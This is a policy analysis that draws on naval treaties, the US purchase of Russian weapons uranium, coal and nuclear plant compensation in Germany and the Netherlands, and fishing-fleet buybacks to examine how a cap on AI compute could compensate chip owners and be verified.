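The Admiralty was slow to help the armor makers. In July 1923 it admitted in Parliament that some plants would stand idle and that it was paying nothing to maintain them (Hansard, 1923). In 1925 it signed an agreement with the armor makers, who promised to keep their plants and skilled staff ready if it bought armor only from them. That year Vickers and Armstrong received £86,000 each, John Brown £49,078 and Cammell £41,365. The total of about £262,000 was roughly 6% of the orders that Beardmore alone had lost.

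The government hid much of this support in the price of armor. A member of Parliament pointed out in Hansard (1926) that one of the country's five armor plants could meet all the country's needs until 1931. Eight days later, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, explained that each firm received a share of the orders at prices that allowed for the higher cost of small quantities. In Hansard (1927) he insisted that the Admiralty paid only for armor it had ordered. Yet Hansard (1929) lists £89,997 paid in the previous financial year "for maintenance of productive capacity", spread over that year's orders.

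The payments did not keep the industry prosperous. Cammell paid no dividend from 1923 until it merged its steelworks with those of Vickers and Armstrong in 1929, and in 1926 John Brown missed its dividend for the first time in 50 years. Shipbuilders on the Clyde in Scotland also failed to find profitable work for yards they had expanded to build warships (Peebles, *Warship Building on the Clyde*, 1986). The treaty was only one cause, since the end of the war had already cut orders and left Britain with too many steelworks. John Brown said in 1920, before anyone had proposed the treaty, that it had no further use for its armor department.

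Britain paid its armor makers so that it could build battleships again in the 1930s, largely regardless of how much they had lost. Under a compute cap, the same policy would preserve chip factories for use after the agreement ended, but it would also make it easier to break out of the agreement.

### Battleships and chips

The 15 older American ships were near the end of their service, so the government could give them up at little cost. The treaty's replacement table, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, gives their ages as 13 to 20 years, with an average of 16.5. Based on the treaty's 20-year service life, they had about 17% of their value left. AI fleets are much younger. A compute cap that retired only old chips would hardly reduce capacity, so a sharp cut would reach chips with most of their earning years left.

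Scrapping a half-built battleship saved the government the money it would have spent on finishing and operating the ship. Switching off an installed chip saves its owner very little, because the chip needs little more than power and upkeep. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour, an H100 in constant use earns $17,520 a year, about 36 times the cost of its electricity. A half-built data center is closer to a half-built ship, because the owner can still avoid buying the chips, usually the most expensive part. Negotiators could copy the treaty's exception for the Colorado and West Virginia by letting owners finish sites that were almost ready.

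**Alternative uses.** Battleship hulls had few other uses. The New York Tribune expected the Navy to turn some of the suspended ships into merchant vessels, but the treaty allowed them only to be sunk, broken up or used as targets, apart from the carrier conversions and a few French and Italian training ships. A ship stripped of her guns and armor could not return to service as easily as chips can move from inference back to training, which takes only hours. The naval powers therefore needed far less monitoring than the parties to a compute cap would.

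The ships were public property, so the American government could give them up without compensating an owner, but nearly all American AI chips belong to companies. In the deficiency act of 1922, Congress compensated some private losses and not others. It paid naval subcontractors for finished material and provided $180,930 for land that the president had taken for a naval air station. It also provided $100,000 to fight citrus canker, a plant disease, but forbade officials to spend any of it on compensating growers for destroyed trees. Owners of chips idled for safety reasons would probably be treated like the growers.

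The Washington Naval Treaty is a better guide to canceled construction and its effects on suppliers than to a cap on working chips. Battleships earned no income and only governments bought them, so when governments stopped ordering, demand disappeared and taxpayers saved money. Under a compute cap, customers would still want AI services, and the higher price of the remaining chips would give every owner a reason to resist or evade the next cut.

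After the initial scrapping, the treaty required no further cuts of that kind from the United States. It fixed tonnage until at least the end of 1936 and dealt with technical progress by limiting guns to 16 inches and restricting how far navies could rebuild their old ships. The parties also agreed to meet after eight years to consider new technology. Hughes had to ask Congress and the Navy to accept one large loss, when the country was already tired of paying for warships. Under a falling compute cap, owners would have to make new sacrifices every year in a business that was still growing.

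## The purchase of Soviet bomb uranium

The United States received no payment for the battleships it scrapped under the Washington Naval Treaty, but in the 1990s it began paying Russia to give up weapons material. Under an agreement signed on February 18, 1993, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of uranium from its nuclear weapons program, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power plants. Deliveries ran from 1995 to 2013. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, estimates that Russia earned up to $17 billion, of which about $13 billion went to its treasury. The Moscow Times (2013) attributes a similar total to the American energy secretary.

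Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the sale in 1991. The US government worried that terrorists or hostile states might get hold of the uranium as the Soviet Union fell apart. Russia was nearly bankrupt and needed money to pay its nuclear workers, according to *20 year US Russian nonproliferation program ends* (Saldava 2013).

### How the sale worked

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Power plants need fuel with 4–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the percentage, and the industry measures this work in separative work units (SWU). A power company normally buys natural uranium from a mining company and pays an enrichment plant separately to enrich it.

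The negotiators priced the Russian fuel in the same two parts, as if a plant had made it from natural uranium. Enrichment accounted for about two-thirds of the value and the uranium for the rest. The governments agreed on at least 10 tons of weapons uranium a year for five years, then at least 30 tons a year. They left the price to two state companies, Tenex for Russia and the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) for the United States. Timbie (2004), a State Department adviser who worked on the program, recalls in *Energy from Bombs* that the parties settled the price last, at $82.10 per SWU. The 500 tons represented about 92 million SWU, so Russia could expect about $7.5 billion for enrichment. Officials expected the total, including the natural uranium, to be about $12 billion.

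USEC resold the fuel to power companies it already served. Customers sent natural uranium to USEC and paid for enrichment, and USEC supplied Russian fuel instead of enriching their uranium. USEC could therefore pay Tenex from its ordinary sales. In a full year, Russia diluted 30 tons of weapons uranium into 915 tons of fuel. In return, it received about $450 million for enrichment, plus natural uranium worth about $250 million.

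Diluting the weapons uranium took a lot of enrichment work. Mixing it with natural uranium would have left too much of two unwanted isotopes in the fuel, so Russia made a special blending material from its old enrichment waste. Making this material used about 4 million SWU a year, nearly three-quarters of the 5.5 million that USEC paid for. Timbie concludes that the process made economic sense only as a way to eliminate weapons material. It did keep Russian enrichment plants busy.

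USEC paid for the enrichment within 60 days of receiving the fuel, according to an audit for Congress, GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000). Because USEC paid after delivery, the United States bought only uranium that Russia had already made unusable in bombs. Russia could protect itself by stopping shipments. At the full delivery rate, it was never owed more than about $75 million for enrichment, so neither side had to trust the other with much money. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* let either party leave with 12 months' notice.

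### Checking the dilution

Russia could have cheated by making new reactor fuel in its ordinary plants and keeping the weapons uranium. American monitors therefore visited the four Russian sites that processed the material. They watched workers cut the metal into chips, burn it to an oxide, purify it, turn it into a gas and blend it.

Later the United States fitted instruments to the outside of the pipes at the blending points. They measured enrichment and flow in the three pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the blending material and the finished fuel. Consistent readings showed that the plant was diluting weapons uranium. Russian monitors could visit USEC's site and the five American factories that made the fuel, to confirm that the United States used the uranium only for peaceful purposes.

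GAO found that American officials could not enter the facilities where Russia took its warheads apart, so they could confirm that weapons-grade uranium was being diluted but not that it came from a warhead. This mattered more for counting warheads than for preventing theft, since weapons-grade uranium is dangerous wherever it comes from.

### The third that Russia was not paid for

American uranium producers had reason to resist the program. Soviet sellers had taken more than 15% of the US market by 1991, sometimes at prices 70% below American ones. In 1992 the Commerce Department began requiring a deposit of 116% of the value of Russian uranium, which stopped imports. A settlement later that year exempted the enrichment part of the warhead fuel and contracts signed before March 5, 1992. It barred new sales of natural uranium unless the market price rose above $13 a pound, which did not happen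 for years.

Under the original contract, USEC would pay for the natural uranium only when it used or sold the material, and it could do neither. The uranium piled up, and Russia received about two-thirds of the fuel's value. In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the uranium and a quota that would rise from 4% of the US market in 1998 to 37% in 2009. Western companies then negotiated to buy the uranium but withdrew when prices looked weak. Russia halted deliveries three times over the problem, and by the end of 1998 it was 9 tons of weapons uranium behind schedule.

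The two governments settled the dispute in March 1999. The US Department of Energy paid $325 million for the uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries and promised to keep it off the market for ten years. Three Western companies gained an option on most of the later uranium, at a market-linked price with a minimum. Russia could take home whatever the companies did not buy.

### A private company in the middle

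USEC also had its own reasons to limit Russian deliveries. According to Neff's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, when Russia offered to dilute 18 tons of weapons uranium in 1997, USEC agreed to take fuel from only 12 because larger imports would have left its enrichment plants underused. The government still owned USEC then. Arms Control Today's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* argues that officials who wanted to raise USEC's sale value had repeatedly worked against the uranium program.

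Investors bought USEC in July 1998. Its contract with Tenex fixed the enrichment price until the end of 2001, with increases for inflation, and market prices soon fell below that price. In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as the American buyer unless the government paid it $200 million. GAO found that USEC was still making money on the Russian fuel, though less than the company had expected. Neff puts USEC's profit before 2000 at about $30 per SWU, which would be roughly $134 million on the 1999 deliveries. The government refused to pay and interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped its demand.

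The next dispute was over prices after 2001. USEC proposed a discount from a three-year average of market prices just before it announced the closure of one of its two enrichment plants and filed a trade case against its European competitors. Both were likely to raise American prices. Neff warned that Russia might abandon the program if USEC resold the fuel at a markup of 40% or more. Sewell's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* defended USEC and argued that Neff's remedies would harm the program. The formula the governments approved in 2002 kept the average and the discount but allowed adjustments to ensure that Russia received at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. USEC ultimately paid about $8 billion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). Sales of natural uranium, which became more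 expensive in the 2000s, probably account for most of the rest of the $17 billion.

Some Russian critics said the price was a tenth of what it should have been. At a hearing in 1999, members of parliament proposed leaving the agreement, but parliament rejected the idea. Rybachenkov, who testified for the foreign ministry, replied that Western experts thought Russia would still have 700 tons of weapons uranium. He said Russia might have found a more generous buyer, such as Saddam Hussein, but its treaty commitments ruled out such a sale.

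### What the program cost taxpayers

Neff writes that the program was meant to be "budget neutral" for the United States, with fuel sales covering its costs. Most of the money came from power companies, which needed fuel anyway. GAO does not give a net total, but its audit and Timbie's account list the main public outlays up to about 2001.

| Public outlay | Amount | What the government got back |
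|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium from 1995 and 1996 | $157 million | It kept the uranium |
| Natural uranium from 1997 and 1998 | $325 million | It kept the uranium |
| Monitoring, spent or planned to 2001 | $89 million | Nothing |
| Advance to Russia for Ukraine's fuel | $160 million | Russia repaid it in fuel |
| Work at the closed Ohio plant, including standby | $630 million | A reserve plant |

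The uranium purchases and monitoring together come to $571 million, or about 3% of Russia's $17 billion. The government could use or sell the uranium, so its final loss was probably smaller. Including the $630 million for the Ohio plant would more than double the total, but that money also covered other work, and USEC closed the plant partly because of a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity.

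The American uranium industry bore costs that do not appear in the budget. Industry employment fell 24% between 1995 and 1999. GAO attributes the fall in uranium prices partly to the Russian program and partly to USEC's sales of uranium that the Energy Department had given it. A government that bought idled chips and resold them would put similar pressure on chipmakers.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States would not let USEC sign the uranium contract until the parties had settled Ukraine's claim, so Ukraine could hold up a deal between two much larger powers.

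The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on January 14, 1994, and USEC and Tenex signed their contract the same day. Ukraine agreed to send all the warheads to Russia and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Within ten months, Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. In private letters, Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's oil and gas debt to compensate it for smaller, tactical warheads that it had already handed over.

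The United States advanced Russia $160 million to finance the fuel and deducted it from later uranium payments. The advance comes to about $84,000 per strategic warhead, compared with about $600,000 for each of 20,000 warheads under the original $12 billion estimate for Russia's uranium. The comparison is rough because Russia had to pay for dilution and the 20,000 figure assumes 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead. The United States also helped Ukraine dismantle its missiles and bombers.

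Russia supplied the fuel, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, but Russia later broke its political promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A state that gave up compute for security assurances would face the same risk, while one paid in goods at each step could stop giving up compute if deliveries stopped. States that host foreign-owned chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, might be able to bargain as Ukraine did, because a cap would need their cooperation even if they did not own the hardware.

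### Uranium from Kazakhstan

The United States also made a much faster purchase in 1994. Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a poorly protected factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet program to make submarine fuel. In Project Sapphire, an American team packed the material over several weeks and flew it to Tennessee that November. Estimates of the compensation, in cash and aid, range from about $10 million to $25 million. At the price expected in the Russian contract, about $24,000 a kilogram, the uranium would have been worth about $14 million.

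Because the uranium left the country at once, the United States needed no monitoring in Kazakhstan and no price formula for later years. Buying and removing chips at once would suit small clusters, whose owners the MIRI draft already proposes to buy out, but it works badly for a data center with 100,000 chips that its owner wants to keep running.

### Would the same conditions hold for chips?

The uranium purchase was cheap for the American government because the diluted uranium had a civilian market. Dilution removed its military value but left fuel that power companies would buy. AI chips have a larger civilian market, but no process removes their ability to train dangerous models while preserving their other uses. Under a limit on training runs, owners can keep serving customers and have little need for a buyer. Under a limit on total capacity, a government that bought the surplus chips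 could not resell their computing power, because the cap would forbid anyone to use it. The government could recover money only by selling the chips to countries with spare allowances, where they would keep running.

Russia was also short of cash and had few other customers. In 1999 the uranium program supplied almost 3% of the Russian government's revenue. No payment that China could plausibly offer would matter as much to the United States. In the earlier example of an equal ceiling, the United States would idle 60 units of compute. That would strand hardware worth about $830 billion at 2025 prices, almost 50 times what Russia earned from the uranium.

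An American purchase from China would be smaller. Half of China's estimated 4.4 million H100-equivalents would cost about $69 billion at the same price. But China is trying to acquire more chips, so it would be reluctant to sell. The sellers most like Russia in 1993 are indebted firms such as CoreWeave, which might accept an offer from their own government if a cap threatened their loans.

The buyer's security benefit is the part of the uranium deal that applies best to AI compute, because each government would gain if the other had less compute for dangerous training. However, Russia sold uranium its military no longer needed, while chip owners would give up machines they still wanted, except perhaps the oldest. Each government would also want the other to pay.

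Timing would also be harder, because a chip loses most of its value within five years, while weapons uranium kept most of its usefulness over the two decades Russia took to work through it. A buyer would have to pay for chips quickly. The buyer could wait until after delivery to pay only if the owner destroyed the chips or shipped them away, because a chip that is switched off can be turned on again the next day.

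The conditions for the purchase did not last. In 2008 the United States agreed to let Russia sell enriched uranium directly to American power companies after 2013, up to 20% of the market. Russia, by then much richer, declined to extend the program and said its own nuclear industry needed the remaining surplus. The fuel consultancy UxC expected people to look back on the purchase as a "unique occurrence". The owners of AI chips already have money and other customers, as Russia did by 2013.

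## Compensation for closing power plants in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany and the Netherlands ordered private companies to close power plants that could still have earned money, whereas Russia chose to sell its uranium. Germany promised its two main producers of lignite power €4.35 billion and paid owners of hard-coal plants through auctions. The Netherlands gave its newest coal plants ten years' notice and no money. RWE, a German company with plants in both countries, was promised €2.6 billion for German units that mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s and got nothing for a Dutch plant that opened in 2015.

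### How Germany settled on €4.35 billion

Lignite is a soft brown coal with so little energy per ton that companies burn it next to the mine. In January 2019 a commission of politicians, companies and civic groups proposed that Germany stop using coal for power by 2038, and parliament passed a closure law in August 2020. The law granted €2.6 billion to RWE in the west and €1.75 billion to LEAG in the east for closing their lignite plants.

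The European Commission had to approve these payments, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) sets out how Germany defended the one to RWE. Germany had ruled out an auction because RWE and LEAG controlled 90% of lignite capacity and each plant's closing date affected the plans for its mine. It had also considered a national minimum price for carbon dioxide, but too low a price would have closed plants slowly and too high a price might have closed many at once. Closing the plants without payment would have interfered more with property rights and invited lawsuits.

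RWE estimated its damage at €8.7 billion, made up of €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs. It accepted less than a third of this total and gave up its right to sue. Germany agreed to pay in ten yearly installments up to 2029, which reduced the present value of the compensation to about €1.7 billion.

### What the European Commission examined

EU law generally forbids governments to favor particular companies with public money unless the Commission approves. The Commission therefore asked what RWE would have received if Germany had ordered the closures. It concluded that German law would have required no payment.

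The German constitution protects property but lets parliament limit how owners use it. The state owes compensation only when a limit places an exceptional burden on an owner, and it should first try to relieve that burden by giving the owner more time. The Commission cited a 2009 Constitutional Court ruling on a farmer whose permit for keeping laying hens predated stricter welfare rules. He had expected to recover his investment over 15 to 20 years, but the court held that owners have no right to stay under the old rules until they have recovered their investment.

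RWE's case was weaker than the farmer's. Of its 16 units, 14 would be fully written off by the time they closed. The other two, opened in 2012, would still have a book value of about €570 million in 2030, but RWE had more than seven years' notice that they would close. Even repaying that book value in full would have cost Germany less than a quarter of what it promised.

The Commission could still approve the payment if RWE would otherwise have kept its plants running and if the payment did not exceed the company's lost profits. Germany's first calculation did not convince the Commission. Some of its forecasts ran to 2061 and assumed that plants could operate for up to 70 years.

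In December 2022, Germany submitted a much narrower calculation that counted profits from only eight units, and only until the end of 2026. It used prices from futures contracts, which fix the price of electricity or emission permits for later delivery. RWE's estimated loss was €2.2 billion, or €2.0 billion once the Commission disregarded 2026. Both figures exceeded the €1.7 billion present value of the payments, so the Commission approved the payments in December 2023.

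The shorter calculation worked because the average German electricity price had risen from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. Germany had set the sum before prices rose and found a sufficient justification for it afterward. It also kept the sum the same when RWE agreed in 2022 to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038. In return, two older units could run for 15 more months while prices were high. A government negotiating compensation for chips would face the same difficulty, because a sum that looks generous at signing may look low two years later.

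LEAG waited longer for approval, until November 18, 2025, when the Commission cleared its payment, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants*. Clean Energy Wire gives the closing dates as 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. The payment is capped at €1.75 billion and covers fixed costs, including support for workers, and lost profits, which officials will calculate with an approved formula, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* reports. The formula is needed because nobody can reliably forecast in 2025 what a plant would have earned in 2038.

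### Auctions for hard-coal plants

Hard-coal plants can run on imported fuel and have many owners, so Germany could make the owners compete. Owners of these plants, and of lignite plants below 150 megawatts, bid the price per megawatt at which they would stop burning coal. Each winner received the amount it had bid. The federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held seven auction rounds between 2020 and 2023.

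When owners offered more capacity than the regulator wanted to close, it divided each bid by the plant's past yearly emissions per megawatt. Suppose one plant emits 5,000 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt and its owner bids €100,000 per megawatt, while another emits 2,000 tons and its owner bids €80,000. Closing the first costs €20 per ton of yearly emissions and closing the second costs €40, so the regulator prefers the first bid even though it is higher.

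| Round | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity awarded (MW) | Accepted bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047–150,000 |
| Third, 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €0–155,000 |
| Last, 2023 | 542 | about 280 | €45,000–85,200 |

The first auction round worked as intended. The average accepted bid was €66,259 per megawatt, well below the legal maximum of €165,000, and the total was €317 million, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). RWE's lignite payment was about €295,000 per megawatt, more than four times as much. This comparison makes the auction look somewhat better than it was, because lignite plants have cheap fuel and their owners also have mines to restore.

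By the third round there were too few bidders. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that every bid won and the average bid rose to €102,799. Without competition, an owner had little reason to ask for less than the maximum.

The maximum bid was due to fall, so that owners who waited would get less. Argus Media's *Germany agrees on hard coal tenders maximum bid* describes a draft law that would have lowered it from €165,000 for 2020 to €49,000 for 2026. Parliament chose a smaller reduction, to €89,000, which allowed a bid of €85,200 to win in the last round.

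The threat of closure without pay gave owners another reason to bid. In the last round, bids fell about 262 megawatts short of the target. The regulator therefore ordered the oldest plant on its list, an EnBW unit of nearly 780 megawatts, to stop burning coal after 30 months. EnBW received nothing, although the same capacity would have earned about €35 million at the lowest winning bid. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) reports that 41 plants with 10.7 gigawatts closed through the auctions and three more, with 1.4 gigawatts, by order. From 2027 all remaining hard-coal plants will close by order, without payment.

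An auction may return little of a new asset's cost to its owner. The Swedish state company Vattenfall opened its Moorburg plant in Hamburg in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* lists both of the plant's 800-megawatt units among the first winners. Even at the highest accepted bid, Vattenfall would have received €240 million, or 8% of the cost. It based its bid on the plant's future earnings, which it expected to be low.

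Environmental groups criticized the auctions for paying owners to close unprofitable plants, according to Clean Energy Wire. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid* reports that the European Commission approved the auctions because it expected competition to keep payments low, but left open whether they counted as state aid. A similar auction for AI chips would probably attract the same kind of seller. While computing is scarce, owners of old chips would bid first and owners of new ones would hold out for the maximum price.

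### Nuclear plants and a broken promise

Germany's nuclear plant owners had a stronger legal claim than its coal plant owners. A 2002 law allotted each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce before closing. In late 2010 parliament extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last in 2022.

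The Constitutional Court ruled on the reversal in December 2016. It held that parliament had limited the use of the plants without expropriating them, and that the closing dates were lawful. But it found two faults in the reversal. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all the electricity that the 2002 law had allotted them. Owners also received no compensation for investments they had made between October 28, 2010 and March 16, 2011, a period of less than five months when they could reasonably rely on the extension.

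Parliament passed an amendment in 2018 to repair the law, but it was to take effect only after the European Commission had approved it or confirmed that approval was unnecessary, and the Commission did neither. In September 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the amendment had never come into force. The court also objected that owners had to try to sell their unused allotments to competitors before they could claim compensation, without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

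The government settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion, a figure the legal publisher Lexxion also reports. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The payments to Vattenfall and RWE were almost entirely for electricity they could no longer produce, so taxpayers paid far more for the lost allotments than for the wasted investments.

RWE argued that the nuclear settlement entitled lignite owners to similar treatment. The Commission disagreed because no law had ever promised them a fixed amount of output. A compute agreement could easily create such a promise. If a government published ten years of computing allowances for each company and then cut them faster than scheduled, the companies could cite the nuclear ruling, at least in Germany. An agreement that reserved the right to tighten its limits at any time would give owners a weaker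 claim and lenders less certainty.

### Ten years' notice in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliament passed a law in December 2019 banning the use of coal for electricity. Older plants had to stop first, and the three newest, which opened in 2015 and 2016, could burn coal until the end of 2029. The law offered these three no general compensation. Their owners could use the ten years to earn back part of their investment or convert the plants to another fuel, such as wood pellets.

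The Netherlands did pay compensation when it gave short notice. Vattenfall had to close its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam within days of the law taking effect and received €52.5 million. In 2022 the government limited all coal plants to 35% of their maximum yearly emissions, much like a compute cap. It provided for compensation because the limit added a new restriction to the 2030 deadline, then lifted the limit that June, when gas ran short.

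RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, sued in The Hague. The district court rejected their claims on November 30, 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, but found that it struck a fair balance between the public interest and the companies' interests. The court reasoned that the companies could foresee stricter climate rules when they decided to build, and that the long transition reduced their losses. The companies had argued that conversion would be unprofitable without subsidies, but the court treated that as a commercial risk.

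Notice also gave owners a chance to profit from a change in the market. The owner of the third new plant, in Rotterdam, had agreed to close it early for a subsidy of up to €212.5 million. The owner withdrew from the agreement in late 2021, after electricity prices had risen, and kept the plant running.

### Why RWE and Uniper could also go to arbitration

An investment treaty lets a company from one member state bring a claim against the government of another without its own government's help. A panel, usually of three arbitrators, decides whether the host state has broken the treaty, for example by expropriating an investor without payment or treating it unfairly. The panel can award damages but normally can't repeal the law that prompted the claim. Domestic owners can't bring these claims, so a treaty can protect a foreign company better than its local competitors.

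The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 gives energy investors this protection. Vattenfall used it in 2012 to seek about €4.7 billion from Germany for its nuclear plants, while the German owners could sue only in German courts. Vattenfall dropped the case as part of the 2021 settlement, which paid it about 30% of that sum. LEAG's Czech shareholders told the European Commission that they too could have won compensation under the treaty.

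RWE filed a claim of €1.4 billion against the Netherlands in February 2021, and Uniper followed in April. Neither case reached a decision on the coal ban. Uniper nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia stopped delivering gas, and the German government required it to withdraw the claim as a condition of its rescue.

In May 2021 the Netherlands asked German courts to declare the RWE and Uniper arbitrations inadmissible. That September the EU's highest court ruled, in *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy*, that investors from one EU country cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty to bring arbitration against another. Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed that ruling in July 2023 and granted the Dutch request. RWE gave up its claim, and the arbitration formally ended in January 2024.

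The outcome therefore gives little indication of whether ten years' notice satisfies an investment treaty. The dispute over arbitration within the EU also continues. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Dutch Supreme Court is considering how far the EU rulings affect arbitrations already under way, and an adviser's opinion is due in October 2026.

The Netherlands and the EU left the Energy Charter Treaty in June 2025, but it protects existing investments for another 20 years, and investors from outside the EU can still bring claims during that period. Chip owners' treaty rights would vary, since the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other and many of their companies' foreign data centers are in third countries. Governments that agreed on a compute cap could prevent most such claims by excluding them in the agreement.

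### The Nexperia claim

The Netherlands already faces a treaty claim from the chip industry. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and other products. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, bought it for about $3.6 billion. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared the chief executive would move technology and production to China. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's products, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, according to Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog.

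The order lasted seven weeks, but Wingtech is claiming up to $8 billion under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. It gave formal notice in October 2025, which opened a six-month period for reaching a settlement. NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026) reports that the company intends to begin arbitration. The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* (2026) dates the arbitration request to January 2026 and also describes a separate lawsuit in a Chinese court.

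Wingtech is unlikely to recover the full amount, according to legal experts cited by Techzine. The claim is more than twice what Wingtech paid for Nexperia. An Amsterdam court also removed the Chinese management in a case brought by Nexperia's own executives, and China restricted exports. Arbitrators would have to separate the effects of both from the effect of the government's order.

The order took control of one foreign-owned company, whereas a compute cap would limit everyone's use of a product. A cap that treated foreign and domestic data centers alike would be easier to defend. Still, the claim is a sign that owners in the chip industry will use investment treaties, and that even a brief intervention can lead to a demand for billions. A rule that shut down only Chinese-owned data centers in Europe would invite a similar case.

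### Notice periods for chips

Ten years is a quarter of a coal plant's forty-year life, but the same fraction of a chip's five-year life is only 15 months. Five years' notice would strand no chip that owners already had. Much shorter notice can therefore substitute for compensation when assets wear out quickly.

In the earlier example of 100,000 H100-equivalents under a cap that falls threefold a year, the owner wrote off $2.19 billion on idle chips over five years. If the first cut came a year later, the loss would be $1.57 billion, and if it came two years later, $0.97 billion. Each year of notice is thus worth about $600 million to the owner, a fifth of what the chips cost.

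This works only if the owner stops buying chips. Hardly anyone in Europe wanted to build another coal plant during the notice period, but AI companies have been adding chips so fast that a year after the announcement, most of their fleet would be new. Governments could refuse any protection for chips bought after the announcement. A legal study for the German environment ministry similarly argued that investments in coal plants made after 2010 deserved little protection, because the government's direction was clear by then.

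Lawsuits might also take too long. The nuclear owners waited ten years for their settlement and could still use the money, but a chip company might go bankrupt in that time. Its lenders would want payment terms in place before the cap is first cut.

Lost profits might be easier to calculate for chips than for power plants. German electricity companies can sell their output about three years ahead, which is why the Commission trusted a short forecast. Three years is a small part of a coal plant's life but more than half of a chip's. The proposed futures contracts on computing time could therefore put a price on most of a chip's remaining income.

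The strongest objection to compensating owners with extra time is that the harm could happen during that time. Another year of burning coal adds a roughly known amount of carbon dioxide, but another year of unrestricted AI training could produce the system that the agreement is meant to prevent. Advance notice therefore suits cuts in total capacity, where harm builds up gradually, better than limits on large training runs.

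## How owners responded to payment: fishing fleets and HFC-23

Owners of German coal plants could do little to increase their compensation except bid high, because a new plant takes years to build. A fishing fleet or a chemical factory's output is easier to change. Some boat owners whom governments paid to leave a fishery came back with other boats, and some factories that earned money by destroying the waste gas HFC-23 produced more of it. Chips resemble boats more than power plants, because a company can order more soon after hearing that a government might pay for them.

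### Boats that catch more every year

Many governments protect fish by limiting the number of boats or the days they spend at sea, but crews keep getting better at finding and catching fish. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep. It resembles the algorithmic progress that lets the same chips train a more capable model.

Creep also hides the decline in fish stocks that it causes. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle 2024) uses the standard equation, in which catch equals fishing effort times fish density times the boats' efficiency. If density falls by 3% a year while efficiency rises by 3%, the catch per day at sea stays about the same, and a manager who ignores creep will think the fish are doing well. Lobster fishers in Norway adopted a better trap in the 1980s, and their catch rates afterward suggested a stable population. *Technological creep masks continued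 decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* corrects for the trap and finds a steep decline.

In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of creep, most of them between 2% and 4% a year. The University of British Columbia's summary of their review gives an average of 2%, at which ten boats would have the fishing power of 20 after 35 years. Shorter studies tend to find faster creep. Palomares and Pauly fitted the yearly percentage as 13.8 × T^−0.511, where T is the length of the study in years. This gives about 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a century-long one. They suspect the pattern arises because researchers tend to publish when a new device is spreading quickly. Hoyle thinks the long studies are also biased, because they miss equipment added to old boats and the knowledge crews accumulate.

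Other estimates are somewhat higher. A model in *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* best matches the world's 20th-century catches with creep of about 5% a year, enough to make fish ten times easier to catch in 50 years. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives a newer estimate of 3.5% a year on average, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

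All of these rates are much slower than progress in AI training algorithms. At 3.5% a year, a fleet takes about 52 years to become six times as effective, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold improvement in training algorithms each year. Lowering a fishing limit by 3.5% a year would offset the creep, and if boats last 30 years, about that share of the fleet retires each year anyway, so creep alone strands few boats. Governments resorted to buybacks because their fleets were already too large.

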